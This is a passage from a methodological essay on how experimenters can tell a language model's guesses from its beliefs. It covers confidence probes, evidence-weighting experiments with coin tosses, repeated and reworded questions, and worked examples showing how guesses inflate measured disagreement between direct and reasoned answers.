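Some models answered "I don't know" even though the prompt required an answer in a fixed format. The probe scored those questions lower than questions the models attempted and got wrong, which suggests that it detects something like confidence as well as accuracy.

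A probe can predict failure despite the limit on a single pass, because it can detect that a list of cup rearrangements is long and random without finding the final order. But under the assumption behind the 1 in 60 ceiling, it cannot identify the guesses that happen to be right. If it could, a fixed-depth method could exceed the ceiling by keeping the model's answer whenever the probe predicted success and otherwise naming another of the 60 orders.

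### How much new evidence an answer withstands

Contrary evidence should overturn a guess more easily than a belief. Suppose a checker who is right nine times in ten disagrees with the model about the order of the cups, and the checker's mistakes are equally likely to be any of the wrong orders. A model that gave each of 60 orders a probability of 1/60 should now be 90 percent confident in the checker's order. A model that was 95 percent confident in its own order should still be about 65 percent confident in it. The experimenter should also have the checker contradict facts that the model certainly knows, because some models may change their answer whenever they are contradicted.

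Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, measured this kind of resistance with a coin of unknown bias. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, an ideal observer who has seen k heads in n tosses gives the next toss a probability of heads of

p = (k + 1)/(n + 2)

An observer who has seen one head in two tosses and an observer who has seen 20 heads in 40 both estimate the probability of heads at 0.5. After one more head, the first observer's estimate rises to 0.60 and the second's only to 0.51, because the second observer started with 20 times as much evidence.

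The researchers call the prediction a belief's content and the amount of evidence it is worth its weight. To measure the weight, they showed nine open models, with 8 to 397 billion parameters, some evidence about the coin followed by m new tosses. They then estimated how strongly the final answer depended on the old proportion of heads, a, and on the new one, S. The weight is

w = m × a/S

For an ideal observer, w equals the number of earlier tosses. If 64 tosses come first and 16 follow, the old proportion should count four times as much as the new one, so w = 16 × 4 = 64.

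The models' direct answers did not behave this way. When the prompt listed 64 tosses one by one, the models treated them as worth between 20 and 53 tosses. When it gave only the totals, they treated the same evidence as worth between 9 and 151 tosses, depending on the model and the wording of the question. Larger models came no closer to 64. Limited depth is unlikely to explain this, because a transformer can count heads in parallel.

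Li and colleagues suggest that the models keep an answer but not the amount of evidence behind it, which they must recover by rereading the text. When the researchers changed the activations of two 8-billion-parameter models to give them a new estimate, 16 further tosses removed most of the change, but a neutral passage of the same length did not. When three models reasoned before answering, they wrote down the old counts and added the new ones. The 64 tosses then had as much weight as 58 to 67 tosses in either format.

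A direct answer that changes easily may not be a guess, because the model may have good evidence in its prompt and fail to weigh it properly. An experimenter can reduce this problem by presenting the evidence in more than one format and comparing each answer's resistance to change with that of answers the model has clearly worked out. The results also show that matching answers can differ in how easily they change. For example, a direct answer and a reasoned answer may both be "55 percent heads", but one may shift much further than the other after the next few tosses.

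### Asking again and asking differently

Repeating a question can show that a model is guessing, but it cannot rule guessing out. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for the same person, which showed that it was guessing. But when Kalai and colleagues asked the same model ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 every time, although the answer is 1. A model can repeat the same few wrong answers without counting, perhaps because it uses a shortcut that gives similar results each time.

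Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied wrong answers that a model repeated in all of 15 random samples. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many repeated errors, or slightly more. A standard method that treats varied answers as a warning sign ranked right answers above varying errors in 82 to 92 percent of pairs, but above repeated errors in only 36 to 54 percent, which is no better than chance.

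Tests of agents show the same problem. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) reports 61 cases in which an agent behaved consistently on a hard task. Of these, 52 were scored as wrong, but about 30 percent of those 52 answers were correct.

A repeated error may also be a false belief, such as a common misconception that the model has learned. An experimenter has to change the question to tell such a belief from a shortcut. The table shows what to expect on a four-option question from a model that has worked out the answer, one that guesses at random and one that always chooses option B.

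| Change | Worked-out answer | Random guess | "Always B" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask again | Stays the same | Varies | Stays the same |
| Put the options in a new order | Same content, new letter | Varies | Same letter, usually new content |
| Reword the question | Stays the same | Varies | Stays the same |
| Change a detail so that another option is right | Moves to that option | Right 1 time in 4 | Right 1 time in 4, if the right letter varies |

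Reordering the options reveals a model's preferences for a letter or position. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* describes a thorough test of this kind, in which models chose between two options, such as two drugs, that differed in four qualities. The researchers showed each option equally often as A and as B, varied the order of the qualities, and sampled every answer three times. A simple formula fitted to some of a model's choices predicted its choices in new cases 80 percent of the time, so the choices were not random. But the quality a model named as most important was the most important one in the formula only 61 percent of the time. A model's account of why it chose an answer, or whether it was guessing, is therefore weak evidence.

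Rewording a question shows whether the answer depends on a memorised phrase. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) also tested the opposite, keeping the words and changing the situation. It asked 12 models whether it makes sense for someone to say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." The models were no more willing to accept paraphrases of such sentences. When the speaker was only reading the first half aloud from a worksheet, acceptance rose by 40 points without reasoning and 53 with it. The models' judgments therefore followed the situation and not just the words. But their written reasoning suggested that they often recalled a known rule about such sentences without working out what the speaker believed, so passing both tests does not show how a model reached its answer.

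An experimenter can test a nearby variant of the cup problem without knowing the right answer. Suppose the model names "blue, green, yellow, red, white". The experimenter adds one entry that swaps the first two cups and asks again in a new conversation. A model that worked out the first order should now say "green, blue, yellow, red, white". A model that guesses among the 60 orders that parity allows will match this only 1 time in 60. Some shortcuts, such as choosing the option with the most familiar name, give the same answer when the question is repeated or its options are reordered, but they usually fail when a small detail changes the right answer.

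An experimenter can also learn from how the model uses an answer later, provided the model can't simply copy it from the conversation. Once "the red cup is fourth" is in the text, the model can use it to find a key under the red cup, whether or not it was a guess. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that avoids part of this problem. A model silently picks a target and then has a conversation about it. After each turn, the researchers ask which target it picked in a separate copy of the conversation, so that the question can't affect the main one. For direct answers, an experimenter can similarly ask for the red cup's place in a copy that contains the list but not the model's earlier answer. If the model had worked out the order, the two answers should be consistent.

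### A test with 1,000 questions

Studies that compare direct and reasoned answers often skip these checks. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) uses the probabilities behind a model's direct answer to measure its belief, and counts the belief as stronger the more the probabilities concentrate on one option. Counting an even spread as a weak belief is fairly harmless. But a model that strongly prefers option B whenever it can't work out the answer would count as having many strong beliefs.

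Suppose an experimenter gives a model 1,000 four-option questions twice, first asking for a direct answer and then for a chain of thought. The model can work out the answers to 700 of the questions in one pass, and on these its direct and reasoned answers disagree 5 percent of the time. It can't work out the other 300 in one pass, and its direct answers to them are uniform guesses. Each guess has a one in four chance of matching the reasoned answer, whatever that answer is.

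| Group | Questions | Agreements | Disagreements | Rate of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within reach | 700 | 665 | 35 | 5% |
| Beyond reach | 300 | 75 | 225 | 75% |
| All | 1,000 | 740 | 260 | 26% |

In 225 of the 260 cases where the direct and reasoned answers differed, the model had no belief about which option was right when it answered directly, so the reasoned answer did not contradict an earlier belief. An experimenter who reports only the last row might therefore wrongly conclude that the model contradicts itself on a quarter of all questions. The 75 agreements in the second group also happened by chance, so they are not evidence that the model is consistent.

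In general, if a share r of the questions is within reach, the rate of disagreement on those is d, and each question has m options, the overall rate is

D = r × d + (1 − r) × (1 − 1/m)

The overall rate therefore changes with factors unrelated to conflicting beliefs. If a newer model can work out 800 of the questions in one pass and still gives conflicting answers to 5 percent of them, the overall rate falls from 26 to 19 percent. If the original model is given questions with ten options instead of four, the rate rises from 26 to 30.5 percent. A ranking of models by this rate could mostly reflect how much each can do in one pass.

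Guesses that aren't random can also produce the 75 percent figure. Suppose the model always picks option B when it can't work out the answer, and its reasoned answers are spread evenly over the four letters. Its direct answer then stays the same each time the experimenter repeats a question, but disagrees with the reasoned answer on 75 percent of questions. This looks like two stable, conflicting beliefs until the experimenter reorders the options and finds that the model still picks B, whichever answer is listed there.

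Even the 35 disagreements within reach may not all be conflicts. If both methods give the same option a probability of 97.5 percent and the software samples each answer, the two answers will differ about 5 percent of the time. The experimenter should therefore measure how often direct answers disagree with each other, and how often reasoned answers do. Some of the remaining cases will be corrections, in which the model first favoured one option and then found a good reason to prefer another, as people often do without being inconsistent.

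### Sorting the questions fairly

In practice, the experimenter doesn't know which 300 questions are beyond reach. Solving the formula for d is risky because the result depends heavily on r, the share of questions within reach. If the experimenter puts r at 68 percent instead of 70, the estimate of d drops from 5 to 2.9 percent. At 72 percent, it rises to 6.9 percent. It is better to sort the questions by whether they are within reach and then count the disagreements in each group.

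The experimenter needs to separate guesses from beliefs by something other than whether the direct and reasoned answers agree. If the experimenter calls a direct answer a guess because it differs from the reasoned one, every remaining direct answer will match its reasoned answer, whatever the model is like. Sorting by whether the direct answer was correct has almost the same effect when the reasoned answers are nearly always right, because a wrong direct answer will then nearly always differ from the reasoned one.

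A safer method is to test variants of each question. The experimenter writes 20 variants with new names and numbers, leaves out the original, and has the model answer them directly. A model that guesses gets about five right, and it gets ten or more right only about 1.4 percent of the time. If the experimenter counts a question as within reach when the model gets at least ten variants right, the rule would therefore misclassify about four of the 300 guessed questions. It makes more mistakes when the model's accuracy is intermediate. A model whose true accuracy on the variants is 60 percent will fall short of ten about 13 percent of the time. The experimenter can reasonably report such borderline questions as a third group.

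The variants must require the same method as the original question. Questions about a single historical fact have no variants with new numbers. For these, the experimenter can instead use the spread of the model's direct probabilities, averaged over different orders of the options, or a correctness probe trained on other questions of the same type.

The structure of a question also helps to separate guesses from beliefs, since direct accuracy in Kurtulush's tests fell as the number of calculations rose. An equals sign can serve as a crude marker. Kurtulush cites a finding by Sprague and colleagues that 95 percent of the benefit of reasoning on MMLU came from items with an equals sign in the question or the model's response. An experimenter sorting questions this way should look for the sign only in the question, since the reasoned response is part of what the study compares.

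The experimenter should choose the rule and its cut-offs on a separate set of questions before looking at any disagreements. Publishing the results for a stricter and a looser cut-off would also let readers see how much the conclusion depends on the cut-off.

### When "it was only a guess" excuses too much

The opposite error is to count real conflicts as guesses. Suppose the rule is too loose and moves 100 of the 700 questions within reach into the guessing group. Conflicts tend to occur on questions where the model is less sure, so these 100 could easily include 25 of the 35 conflicts. The measured conflict rate within reach then falls from 5 percent to 1.7 percent (10 in 600), about a third of its true value.

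The disagreement rate in the guessing group can reveal this mistake. It is now 62.5 percent, or 250 of 400 questions. Uniform guesses should disagree 75 percent of the time, and with 400 questions chance would rarely move that figure by more than about four points. A rate far below 75 percent suggests that the group includes answers the model had worked out, while one far above it suggests that the experimenter used the disagreements to choose the group, or that something is pushing the model away from the right option. Excusing all 260 disagreements and nothing else would make the rate 100 percent, which uniform guessing would not produce.

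A wrong direct answer can also fail to show something the model worked out. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) reports that probes found the right option more often than the models chose it, on every benchmark tested. A probe's success is a reason not to dismiss the model's direct answer as a guess, though it doesn't prove that the model believed the right option.

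Guesses can also be biased. If a model can't work out which of four products is safest but names the same company's product whatever the order of the options, it isn't guessing uniformly, and its choice may reflect a preference that a study of consistency or honesty should report.

Calling an answer a guess also does not describe how the model presents it. If a model picks one of four equally likely options and then says it is 95 percent sure, it has not contradicted an earlier belief about the options, but its stated confidence is 70 percentage points too high. An experimenter can measure that error without deciding whether the model has any beliefs.
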